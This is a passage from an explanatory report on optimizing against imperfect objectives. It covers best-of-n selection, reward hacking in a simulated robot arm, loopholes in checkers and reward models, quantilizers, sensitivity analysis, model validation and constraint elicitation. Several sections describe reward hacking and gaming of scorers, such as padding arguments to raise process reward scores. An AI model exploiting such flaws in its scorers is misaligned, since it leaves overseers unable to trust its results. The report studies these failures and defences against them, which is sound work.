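The theory has also become more favourable to best-of-n. Earlier work judged it by average true quality and found it inferior to more complicated methods. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged it by win rate, or how often the chosen answer is better than an ordinary one. They proved that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if the reward model usually compares pairs correctly and n is chosen well. Too large an n still does damage. Win rate is a reasonable measure for chat, but it hides rare disasters, because an answer that gets someone killed counts as one loss, just as a slightly dull answer does.

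### A robot that relies on a faulty simulator

In most of these experiments, a bad choice meant a wrong answer on a test. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of selection to control a simulated robot arm working near obstacles and human hands. At each decision, a control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a second simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety. The robot carried out the start of the highest-scoring sequence, then chose again. The researchers deliberately put errors into the second simulator, for example by making the arm respond too strongly to commands.

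The results below cover 60 tasks, with the three kinds of simulator error combined:

| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, searching with a faulty simulator was slightly better than not searching, but some tasks got much worse. The robot successfully handed over a can of soda in five of ten attempts with 5 candidates, but in only one of ten with 75. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the researchers chose this task because it showed the effect clearly. In a larger group of tasks near human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, over 50 attempts at each setting.

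Khattar and colleagues then tried a rule that rejects every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe. The rule let through 95 unsafe choices with 5 candidates and 161 with 75 candidates. The safety constraint was present and correctly specified, but the program could check it only through the faulty simulator, and a longer list of candidates contained more movements that were dangerous in reality but safe in the simulation.

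The selection step had no goals of its own, but the complete system could act because the robot moved without waiting for approval. A person could have caught the violations by testing each movement in an accurate simulator, but not fast enough to control a robot arm.

### Designs outside the tested range

Engineers and chemists face the same difficulty when they train a model to predict how good a design will be and then search for the design with the highest prediction. The search strongly tends to leave the range of designs that anyone has tested.

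Suppose a laboratory has tested an alloy containing x% of an additive, for x between 0 and 10. The alloy's true strength is 100 + 8x − 0.3x², but nobody knows this formula. A straight line through the results at 0 and 10% predicts 100 + 5x, which is off by at most 7.5 within the tested range. A search for the highest predicted strength that can use up to 30% additive will choose 30%, where the line predicts 250. The real alloy would have a strength of 70, which is weaker than with no additive.

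The engineer can make the predictor conservative by subtracting a penalty from the score for each percentage point beyond the tested range. If the penalty is 6 per point, the score falls beyond 10%, and the search returns an alloy with a true strength of 150. That is only 3 less than the strength of the best possible alloy, at about 13%. If the penalty is 4 per point, the score still rises by 1 for each extra point, and the search goes to 30%. A penalty that is slightly too small may therefore achieve nothing.

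A protein or an electronic circuit has many features instead of one, so a search can leave the tested range in many more directions. It is also harder to measure how far a new design is from the tested ones. One way to make a predictor conservative is to search during training for designs it overrates, and train it to score them lower.

Designers can usually test a design before anyone relies on it. If they do, an alloy that is weaker than predicted wastes only a day in the laboratory. But the test may measure only the property the model predicted. A strength test, for example, would not reveal that the new alloy corrodes.

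### Loopholes in simulators and checkers

Searches can also exploit a handwritten measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects examples from evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes the best candidates so far and keeps the changes that score well. In one example, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over land. Some evolved to be tall and stiff and scored well by falling over, because a falling body moves fast. Letting every creature settle before the measurement began fixed the problem.

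AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, replaces random changes with a language model that rewrites programs. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) illustrates AlphaEvolve's loop with a geometry problem. One program proposes the centres of a set of circles. A fixed checker rejects malformed proposals and scores the others by computing a radius. The language model then rewrites the first program to increase the radius. The mathematicians decide what the checker measures and must make sure its score reflects the mathematics they care about. They must also prove any general result themselves, since a high score on a few test cases does not prove it.

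*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports on applying AlphaEvolve to many mathematical problems, concludes that the choice of checker greatly affects the quality of the results. A checker can be faulty even when every calculation in it is correct. Suppose a problem requires a function that never falls below zero between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −1,000 × sin²(10πx) is zero at all these points, so it passes, but halfway between them it drops to −1,000. Testing more points would catch this function but not one with faster waves.

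A better checker bounds how far the function can dip between the points. If the function's slope is never steeper than 1 and the points are 0.1 apart, the function can dip by at most 0.05 between them. Requiring a value of at least 0.05 at each point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. This rule also rejects some good functions, such as one that just touches zero.

Checkers that look only at a final answer have a similar gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a checker gives the same score to a valid argument and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. This does no harm if people need only the answer, but if they intend to rely on the reasoning, the objective omits the most important requirement, that the reasoning be valid.

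### Solvers that break written rules

An exact method such as Dantzig's returns only plans that satisfy the written constraints. A learned solver, which imitates past solutions to produce new ones quickly, may return plans that violate them. Violations are most likely near the best plans, because these usually lie at a corner of the feasible set, where some constraints have no slack and a small error can break them.

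Suppose the clinic trains a network to produce timetables. If the clinic must do at least as many checks as operations, the best plan is 20 of each, which uses all 60 staff hours. If the network's numbers of operations and checks have small, independent, bell-shaped errors of equal size, its plan will break the rule on checks, the limit on staff hours, or both about 70% of the time. Reducing the errors makes the violations smaller but not less frequent.

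Suppose the network proposes 20.4 operations and 19.8 checks. This plan needs 60.6 hours and has too few checks, yet its calculated revenue is 141.6, higher than the best legal plan's 140. A manager who compared only revenue would prefer the illegal plan. A quick repair is to cut operations to 19.8, which satisfies both rules and earns 138.6, 1% less than the best plan. Finding the nearest legal plan would give the full 140, but it requires solving another optimization problem, which takes some of the time the network was supposed to save.

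Power dispatch, the choice of how much each power station should produce, has to meet a stricter rule because supply must equal demand. A neural network with random errors will almost never meet this rule exactly. Engineers can let the network set the output of every station but one, then calculate how much the last station must produce to meet the remaining demand. The result may exceed that station's capacity, so the program has to check for that too.

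Like robust optimization, repairs of this kind enforce only the rules that somebody has written down.

### Limits on optimization pressure

Under Goldilocks' law, some intermediate amount of optimization is better than none, but the law does not specify how much. The simplest way to limit optimization is to stop early, which for best-of-n means choosing a smaller n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding the best n, using a sample of answers with known reward model scores and known true quality. The developer has to collect this sample only once, but somebody must be able to judge true quality.

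The method relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as the number of candidates, n, grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any relation between score and quality, but it fails for some. For example, if an answer is good only if its score is in the top 0.1% or between the 50th and 90th percentiles, the chance of a good answer rises from 40% with one candidate to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 45, and rises to 99% with 5,000. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Developers who have not checked this condition could stop at the wrong peak.

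Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true scores. After at least 32 answers, their program divides the answers' scores into two bell-shaped groups and treats the group with the higher average as the right answers. If the other group has the wider spread, the program estimates the crossover point and stops there. The rule improved accuracy and saved computation on problems where over-selection occurred. It can fail if wrong answers have the higher average, which is when the reward model is least reliable.

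A second kind of limit is a penalty for leaving familiar data. Yu and colleagues train a small network to imitate part of the reward model's internal processing on ordinary answers. The network imitates badly when an answer is unusual, so the size of its error measures unfamiliarity:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × imitation error

The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates. The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K problems.

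| Test | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

In one case, the reward model had ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But on the two harder tests, the penalty worked better on its own than combined with the reward model's scores. The penalty also favours answers in the usual format, so it may reject a correct answer in an unusual one. Making the small network more accurate did not help, because it then imitated the reward model well even on strange answers and could no longer be used to detect them.

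A penalty can also apply to the model's distance from the original model. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that penalizing this distance, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, did no better than stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. If the scores have heavy tails, a model can reach very high scores with almost no divergence. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore estimates how heavy the tail is for each question and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy.

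A gentler form of selection picks an answer at random but favors those with higher scores. Khattar and colleagues tried this on their robot with 75 candidates. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, and when it responded too strongly, from 47.8% to 52.2%. When the simulator misjudged the positions of objects, the gain was only about one percentage point. The best setting differed for each kind of error, so an engineer would need to know what was wrong with the simulator to choose it.

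Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, come with a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the error. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of options, such as a language model's ordinary answers or the plans that people usually make. It keeps the fraction q with the highest scores and picks one of them at random. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so for any harm that is zero or positive:

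expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

For example, a program could write 1,600 answers and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Here q is 1/16, so the expected harm is at most 16 times that of an ordinary answer, however wrong the scores are. If the program returned the highest-scoring answer instead, the limit would be 1,600 times. Best-of-16 also has a limit of 16 times. The quantilizer's answers rank higher on average, at the 97th percentile compared with the 94th, but it needs 100 times as many candidates. Sriraman and Block use a related idea in a version of best-of-n that penalizes selection for making unlikely answers much more common. They prove that its win rate does not decline as n grows.

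The quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. If Dantzig had started from menus that people eat, 500 gallons of vinegar would almost certainly not have been on the list. But if one ordinary plan in a million leads to disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% could raise the risk to one in a thousand. At that risk, someone who used it every day could expect a disaster within about three years.

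The guarantee also assumes that the harm from an option does not depend on how many people choose it. A side street may be a good route for the few drivers who normally take it. If a navigation app picks at random from the fastest 1% of routes, it can send up to 100 times as many cars as usual down that street, and the resulting traffic jam does not appear in the base distribution.

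## Sensitivity analysis and model validation: what they can detect

Quantilizers and early stopping limit the damage a faulty objective can do, but they don't identify the fault. Operations researchers have older methods for finding faults before anyone acts on a model's answer. Sensitivity analysis measures how the answer changes when the model's numbers or assumptions change. Validation checks whether the model is good enough for its purpose.

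### The clinic's sensitivity report

Software for linear programming usually prints a sensitivity report with the best plan. The clinic's first model recommended 30 operations and no checks, with revenue of 150. Its report would contain these figures:

| Item | Value in the model or plan | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 60 | One more hour adds 2.5 to revenue |
| Fee for an operation | 5 | The plan stays best down to 4 |
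| Fee for a check | 2 | The plan stays best up to 2.5 |
| Number of checks | 0 | Each check added to the plan costs 0.5 |

The 2.5 in the first row is a shadow price, the change in the best score when a constraint's limit moves by one unit. An extra hour allows half an operation, which adds 2.5 to the score. The next two rows come from ranging, which finds how far one number can move, with the other numbers fixed, before another plan becomes best. The last row is a reduced cost. A check adds 2 to the score but takes an hour that would have added 2.5.

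The report has no row for the rule that every patient comes back for a check, because the software calculates shadow prices only for constraints in the model, and this rule was left out. The figures look reassuring despite the omission, since the fee for a check would have to rise by 25% before the plan changed.

Once somebody adds the rule, the software can price it. Suppose the clinic must do at least d more checks than operations. The best plan uses all 60 hours and does exactly that many checks, so:

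operations = 20 − d/3

checks = 20 + 2d/3

revenue = 140 − d/3

Each further required check therefore lowers the objective value by 1/3. The value of an extra staff hour falls from 2.5 to 2.33 because part of the hour now goes to checks.

The first report is still useful to someone who already suspects that checks matter. At 0.5 each, 20 checks would cost only 10, which the manager might gladly pay. A reader might also question the zero in the last row, but probably wouldn't in a larger model, where the best plan leaves out most activities, nearly all for harmless reasons.

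Sensitivity analysis is better at finding wrong data. A gallon of vinegar weighs more than eight pounds, so Dantzig's 500 gallons added about 4,200 pounds to the menu's score. Changing vinegar's water content from zero to 1% would have cut the score by about 42 pounds, far more than a day's food weighs. An analyst who ranked the entries by their influence on the score would have found vinegar at the top and could have looked up its actual water content.

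### Changing several numbers at once

Each range in the clinic's report holds only if nothing else changes. If an operation earns 4.5 and a check earns 2.3, each fee is within its range. But 30 operations now earn 135 and 60 checks earn 138, so the best plan has no operations.

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together. Its best-known measure is the first-order Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output Y that comes from one input Xᵢ by itself:

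Sᵢ = variance of (the average of Y for each value of Xᵢ) ÷ variance of Y

For example, suppose the clinic can cope with an absent nurse or with an operation that runs long, but having both in one week costs it 40 in cancelled work. Each happens in half of all weeks, independently of the other. The loss is then 40 in a quarter of weeks and zero in the rest, so its variance is 300. The average loss is 20 in weeks when the nurse is absent and zero when the nurse is present. These two averages have a variance of 100, so the index for nurse absence is 100/300, or one third. Long operations also have an index of one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two.

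An analyst who started from a normal week and changed one thing at a time would find no loss from either problem and might conclude that neither mattered.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42% of the sensitivity analyses changed one factor at a time. This method is adequate for linear models, but only 7% of the papers had a model that was clearly linear. Among the papers on business and management, seven changed one factor at a time and four used a global method. The review covered only papers that gave sensitivity analysis a prominent place, so ordinary practice may be worse.

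Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much an analysis misses when it changes one input at a time. If ten inputs can each vary within a range, their possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the ball that just touches the cube's faces, and this ball fills only 0.25% of the cube. Global analysis varies the inputs together, so it can also cover the rest of the cube, and they write that it is unusual to run one without finding errors in the model. One reason modellers avoid global analysis is that it may show a wider range of results than the client wants.

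### Stable scores and plans that fail

In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Laurent El Ghaoui say that sensitivity analysis is aimed at "a completely different question" from robust optimization. Solving a problem again with new data gives the best plan for those data but does not show whether the old plan would still work.

At the clinic, solving the problem again with operations of 2.2 hours instead of 2 lowers revenue by only 9%, but this result assumes that the manager learns the true time before making the timetable. A manager who has already booked 30 operations will run out of staff hours.

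The gap can be much larger. In PILOT4, the industrial problem, data errors of 0.1% could make the optimal plan badly break a constraint. The robust plan satisfies the constraints under all such errors and worsens the objective by less than 1%, so these errors can never worsen the best achievable score by more than that. An analyst who re-solved the problem for each set of data and watched only the score would have seen almost no sensitivity.

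### Testing assumptions as well as numbers

Both methods take the model's structure as given. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposed "sensitivity auditing", which also examines how people built a model and what they use it for. Its checklist of seven rules includes hunting for assumptions and looking out for mathematics used mainly to impress. An auditor also checks whether modellers have exaggerated or understated the uncertainty in their inputs to get a more convenient result.

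*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying a model's mathematical relationships and boundaries as well as its numbers. At the clinic, an analyst could solve the problem with and without the rule on checks. The rule would seem minor if the analyst looked only at revenue, which changes little, but adding it raises the number of checks from zero to 20.

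An auditor can't add a switch to turn a rule on or off in the model until someone has thought of the rule. The search for assumptions is therefore the part of an audit most likely to find a missing constraint, and what it finds depends on whom the auditor asks. An auditor who spoke only to the clinic's accountant might never hear about follow-up checks.

### How operations researchers validate a model

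Sensitivity analysis is only a small part of validation. Landry, Malouin and Oral (1983), in *Model validation in operations research*, divided validation into five kinds, which Pala, Vennix and Kleijnen, in *Validation in Soft OR, Hard OR and System Dynamics*, summarize:

- Conceptual validation asks whether the modellers see the problem from the right perspective and make suitable assumptions.
- Logical validation asks whether the formal model matches that conception of the problem, with no important variable or relationship left out, and whether the program is correct.
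- Experimental validation tests the solution method and how sensitive its solutions are to changes in the model's numbers.
- Operational validation asks whether the recommendations are useful to the people who will apply them.
- Data validation asks whether the data are accurate, complete and suitable.

Sensitivity analysis is part of experimental validation, but a missing constraint is a conceptual or logical fault. If the clinic's staff mentioned follow-up checks and the programmer forgot them, comparing the program with the staff's description would reveal the omission. The comparison would not reveal it if nobody had mentioned the checks, because the program would match the description.

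The practical work often starts with checking the code. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, calls this verification and recommends that programmers explain their code to colleagues line by line. Such checks might have caught the accidental change to the UK's liver scheme in 2019, but they would find nothing wrong with the clinic's program, because it solves the problem as stated.

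Modellers can then ask people who know the work whether the model and its results are reasonable, which Sargent calls face validity. A nurse might not notice what is missing from 5x + 2y, but would probably object to a timetable with no checks.

He also recommends testing extreme conditions. With 10,000 staff hours, the clinic's program would schedule 5,000 operations, which would reveal that it has no limit on patients or operating theatres. It would still schedule no checks, but a tester might not see anything wrong with that.

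Modellers can also replay past decisions, using some of the records to build the model and the rest to test it. Suppose the clinic did about 20 operations and 20 checks in most weeks last year. The program's timetables would have earned 7% more, and a manager who compared only revenue would call that a success. Comparing the timetables would show that the program never schedules a check, and somebody could then ask why the staff always scheduled them.

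A clinic can also run the new program alongside the old system for a few weeks without acting on the new program's output. Staff can compare the two while they still remember why they made their own decisions. This takes extra work and cannot reveal problems that arise only when people follow the advice, such as a traffic jam caused by a navigation app.

Some faults appear only after release, so the last step is monitoring. The liver scheme's committee noticed through monitoring that cancer patients were getting few offers. Monitoring can detect faults only in outcomes that somebody records and examines, and the program may already have done harm by the time a fault is found.

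For large models that affect many people, a practitioner's account published by INFORMS (2012) recommends running the optimizer's plan through a simulation and letting users try their own "what if" scenarios. This helped users see what the plan would do to the whole system. The approach takes time because the simulation often needs more detail than the original model.

There is less evidence about how often organizations do all this. According to Sargent, the development team frequently decides whether its own model is valid, although he thinks users or an independent team would usually be better judges. Modellers most often compare the model with reality by looking at graphs, because they have too little data for statistical tests or cannot meet the tests' assumptions. Often they cannot observe the real system at all, in which case they usually cannot have very high confidence in the model.

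Users' confidence in a model is not a good substitute for validating it. In *Decision-Aiding Models*, Gass (1983) reviewed the difficulties of using operations research in public policy and emphasized the analyst's duty to give users the information they need to judge a model. Pala and colleagues report that he regarded confidence as an attribute of the particular user, not the model. Two managers with the same model and the same test results may therefore disagree about whether to trust it.

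### Learned objectives with thousands of inputs

Global sensitivity analysis works much as before on a small learned model. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) applies Sobol indices to a neural network with eight medical inputs, such as age, glucose and insulin. In three of the five patient records shown in the paper, insulin is zero, probably because nobody measured it. If so, a Sobol index for insulin would partly reflect whether a doctor ordered the test. An analyst can notice this because the input has a name and a plausible range.

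Models with many inputs are much harder to analyse. The usual way of calculating Sobol indices takes N(d + 2) runs of the model, where d is the number of inputs and N is the sample size. With N = 1,000, two inputs require 4,000 runs and 10,000 inputs require about ten million. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only N runs however many inputs there are, and applies it to models of neural networks that run on analog hardware.

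Their method estimates only first-order indices, so it does not measure interactions directly. At the clinic, one could infer the interaction by subtracting the two indices from 1, but this fails when there are many inputs. The true indices can add up to at most 1, but in a test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, random noise made the estimates add up to far more. Portone and colleagues therefore added a rule for discarding indices too small to distinguish from noise.

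It is also unclear what to treat as an input when a model scores texts or pictures. Changing one word at random usually produces nonsense, and changing one pixel usually leaves the score unchanged. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) instead transforms the whole image and measures the influence of the transformation's settings. This reduces the inputs from thousands of pixels to a few settings, but the analysis can detect only sensitivity to the chosen transformations.

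A reward model also has no readable coefficient like the clinic's fee for a check, so its developers cannot test how far such a number could move, but they can study how the model depends on its training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much a reward model's error on a set of test questions would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. This estimate resembles a shadow price for that comparison, and it has the same limitation as the clinic's report, because a comparison that nobody collected has no weight to change.

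### Stress tests of reward models

Testers can also edit answers in ways that should not affect which one is better, and check whether the reward model's ranking changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher. Some edits added spaces or spelling mistakes, and others paraphrased the text.

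The original test's math questions were flawed because every right answer had its result in a box and every wrong answer had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Replaying past data could not have revealed this dependence on format, because the old questions all had the same pattern.

They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. The table shows how often an ordinary model and this more robust one ranked the two answers correctly:

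| Type of question | Ordinary model, original text | Ordinary model, edited text | Robust model, original text | Robust model, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

When the text was edited, the robust model lost less accuracy than the ordinary model in every category, including under kinds of edit it had not trained on. But on safety questions it was less accurate than the ordinary model on both the original and edited text. Its drop there was smaller only because it started lower, so a developer who looked only at the drop would choose the less accurate model.

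*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin et al., 2026) tested five process reward models, which score each step of an argument as well as its result. It took 4,687 solutions to math problems and added redundant steps, reordered steps or inserted phrases such as "clearly". Redundant steps raised the most affected model's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases.

If a program averages the scores of the steps, simple arithmetic explains how padding can work. With k original steps and m added ones:

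change in score = m/(k + m) × (average score of added steps − average score of original steps)

Adding four restatements that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.75, although the argument is no better. Restatements that score lower than the original steps reduce the score instead.

Changing the order of steps hurt a different model most, lowering the correlation between its scores and correctness by 0.152, from 0.381 to about 0.23. Part of this fall may be justified, because reordering sometimes damaged the reasoning. People who checked a sample of 500 edited solutions found such damage in 11.3% of the reordered ones. Shihab and colleagues removed the solutions that failed the check, but people did not check the whole set.

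The models had different weaknesses, and accuracy on ordinary solutions did not reliably predict resistance to the edits. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reward model with a high test score will stay accurate when another system is optimized against it.

Weaknesses can also combine. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) stress-tests trading forecasts by searching for the most harmful combination of forecast errors and market conditions. The worst combination caused a much larger loss than any single stress. The paper suggests tracking this worst-case loss whenever developers update a model, since an update can improve ordinary results and still make the worst case worse.

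All these tests use cases or ranges that somebody chose in advance, but an optimizer may select answers unlike any of them. Sargent warns that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. For a reward model, one of those conditions is the number of answers being compared. A developer who plans to choose among 10,000 answers should therefore check the highest-scoring answers from searches of that size, not only ordinary answers. Somebody has to judge those answers without relying on the reward model's score.

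### What the European Union's definition leaves out

The European Union's AI Act requires testing for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (29 July 2025) place some mathematical optimization outside that definition. The exclusion covers systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimization methods, and it can apply even if those systems use machine learning.

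One of the guidelines' examples is a satellite network that uses a learned model to predict traffic and help allocate power and bandwidth. A learned solver that only approximates an established method to save time would probably fall outside the definition too. A reward model trained on human preferences is harder to exclude, because it supplies a new objective instead of a faster way to maximize an old one.

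The boundary is unclear even for handwritten models. The same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a system AI, but exclude programs that only follow rules written by people. The clinic's linear program could fall on either side.

Critics objected to the exclusion when the Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argued that logistic regression, one of the methods named in the exclusion, meets the Act's definition. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) pointed out that lenders and insurers often use regression to assess risk, and that an AI system doing the same work could count as high-risk. The July text kept the passage. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice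 can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The exclusion changes less than it may seem to, because the European Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems anyway. It matters most in high-risk uses such as lending, where the Act doesn't require developers to test systems that fall outside its definition, although other laws may. The exclusion depends on the technique and how well established it is, but a missing constraint can do as much harm in a familiar linear program as in a new neural network.

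## Ways to find constraints nobody wrote down

Somebody has to add the clinic's rule about follow-up checks to the model before software can calculate how much the rule affects the objective. The nurses know the rule, but they may not realize that it is missing from the model. Finding such rules is called constraint elicitation. Modellers can show people solutions, study past decisions or fit a rule to data, and none of these methods needs a complete list of rules at the start.

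### Solve, object and solve again

The simplest method, which Dantzig and Anne used at home, is to solve the problem, show the answer to people who know the work, turn their objections into constraints and solve it again.

*Diet lecture*, by Dominguez Velad, works through a textbook example with eight kinds of ready-made dinner. The cheapest way to get a week's vitamins is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, for $88.20. To make the diet more varied and healthier, the modeller then requires between 2 and 10 packages of each dinner, at most 40,000 mg of sodium, and between 16,000 and 24,000 calories. No diet satisfies all these rules. The solver's last attempt has too little vitamin B2 and is already at the sodium limit, so the modeller has to relax one of those two rules. With a sodium limit of 50,000 mg, the cheapest diet costs $118.06.

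Meeting the objections raised the diet's cost by 34%, and the final version allows over 7,000 mg of sodium a day. The modeller chose that limit to make the problem solvable, but a doctor might have preferred to relax a different rule. The process therefore needs people who can judge which rules are negotiable as well as people who can spot a bad answer.

How long the loop takes depends on how the modeller turns an objection into a rule. Suppose a nurse sees the clinic's timetable of 30 operations and complains that it has no checks. If the modeller requires at least one check, the next plan has 29.5 operations and one check, and the nurse complains again. At one extra check per round, reaching 20 checks takes 20 rounds. If the modeller instead asks why checks are needed and learns that every patient comes back for one, a single rule requiring as many checks as operations is enough.

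Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested repeated proposals and feedback on a small school timetable. Each of ten schools had to start at one of three times, which allows 59,049 timetables. One language model ran the optimizer, and another played 436 parents, principals and officials, each with a hidden formula for scoring timetables. After a single exchange, 16.7% of them got the best timetable by their own formula. This rose to 26.3% when they tried to mention everything relevant at the start, and to 65.1% when they could respond to one proposal after another.

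These simulated people had an advantage over real ones, because a program showed them whether a timetable was the best possible for them. It also helped a great deal to know what was wrong with a timetable, and not only that something was. Among those who spoke vaguely, 44.0% got their best timetable when they learned only whether a proposal was the best, and 69.7% when they also learned which of their wishes it met.

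Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had worked on Boston's abandoned school timetable, used the loop with real officials in San Francisco. In Boston, computing a timetable took 30 minutes, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches. For San Francisco, he, Martin and Zhen Lian used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to tens of seconds. Officials ticked constraints in a spreadsheet and saw the best timetables that satisfied them. At 30 seconds each, they could try 240 versions in a two-hour meeting, compared with four at Boston's speed.

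The district changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the researchers' paper on the project, reports transport savings of more than $5 million a year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) says that in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved of the changes. But the comparison with Boston doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A new state law required later starts, so San Francisco couldn't keep its old schedule. Its pupils were also learning from home when the planning began, so the changes disrupted fewer family routines.

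The loop stalls when fixing one problem creates another, as when molasses replaced bran in Dantzig's menu. Learned scores make this more likely. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets a score that is far too high. A reviewer who rejects faulty winners one at a time will reject about ten before reaching a sound one if there are 10,000 candidates, and about 1,000 if there are a million. A general rule, such as a limit on length, can remove many overrated candidates at once, but only if they share a feature that the reviewer can describe.

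### Plans that score almost as well

A person who sees only one plan may not notice what it lacks. Brill (1979) argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* that planners should use optimizers to generate alternatives, because models leave out important considerations and the plan that is really best may look inferior in the model. A plan is inferior if another does at least as well on every objective in the model and better on at least one. If the clinic's manager counts only revenue and operations, a plan with 20 operations and 20 checks is inferior to one with 30 operations and no checks. Adding a second objective therefore wouldn't have revealed the better plan unless that objective was related to checks.

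To generate alternatives, the modeller first decides how much of the best score to give up, then searches for very different plans within that allowance. Suppose the clinic's manager would accept revenue of 140 instead of 150. The new problem is:

maximize: y (the number of checks)

subject to: 2x + y ≤ 60; 5x + 2y ≥ 140; x ≥ 0; y ≥ 0

The answer is 20 operations and 20 checks. The manager learns that a 7% difference in revenue separates a plan with no checks from one with 20, and will probably ask how many checks the clinic needs, even if nobody has mentioned the rule.

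The answer matches the missing rule exactly only because 140 happens to be the revenue of the best plan that obeys the rule. If revenue were allowed to fall to 135, the answer would be 15 operations and 30 checks. The method can draw people's attention to a neglected concern, but they still have to decide how much is enough.

A program can do this without being told which quantities matter, by finding the highest and lowest value of every quantity in the model among the acceptable plans. At the clinic, operations range from 20 to 30 and checks from 0 to 20. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) similarly compares near-best plans to find "must-haves", investments that appear in all of them, and "must-avoids", which appear in none. By this test, 20 operations are a must-have at the clinic, but checks are not, because an acceptable plan can have none.

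Energy planners have adopted the method because the cheapest power system may be one nobody wants to live near. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) points out that the method can address concerns nobody can express as a formula, whereas optimizing several objectives at once requires a formula for each.

Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, describe a version for Portugal. In its basic form, each run solves:

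minimize: the sum, over all technologies and places, of weight × capacity built

subject to: total cost ≤ 1.1 × lowest possible cost, and all the technical constraints

After each run, the program raises the weights on whatever appeared most in earlier plans, so the next plan tends to include something else or put the same thing elsewhere. Other runs maximize or minimize the amount of one technology, such as offshore wind. The two kinds of runs produced 260 designs in total.

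No computer can produce all the relevant designs for a large model. Choosing high or low for each of nine technologies gives 512 combinations, but doing the same for each of 100 sites gives about 10³⁰. Somebody has to decide which differences to look for, and may overlook the one that matters. Lombardi and Pfenninger therefore propose showing people a first set of designs and asking for their favourites. A program then finds the features that set those favourites apart and searches for more designs like them, so people don't have to explain their choices.

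Their test simulated people's choices by taking favourites from designs that scored in the top 10% on one of five invented preferences, such as low energy imports. The new set contained more designs that matched these preferences. This is evidence that the method can follow consistent choices, but real people may choose less consistently.

When the objective is learned, the options that score close to the best can all be poor choices. In the alloy example, the straight-line model wrongly favoured 30% additive. An engineer who considered every alloy with a predicted strength within 10% of the highest would see only those with 25 to 30% additive, whose true strength falls from about 113 to 70 as the additive increases. The alloy that is actually strongest, with about 13% additive, would be excluded because its predicted strength is too low.

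### What past decisions reveal

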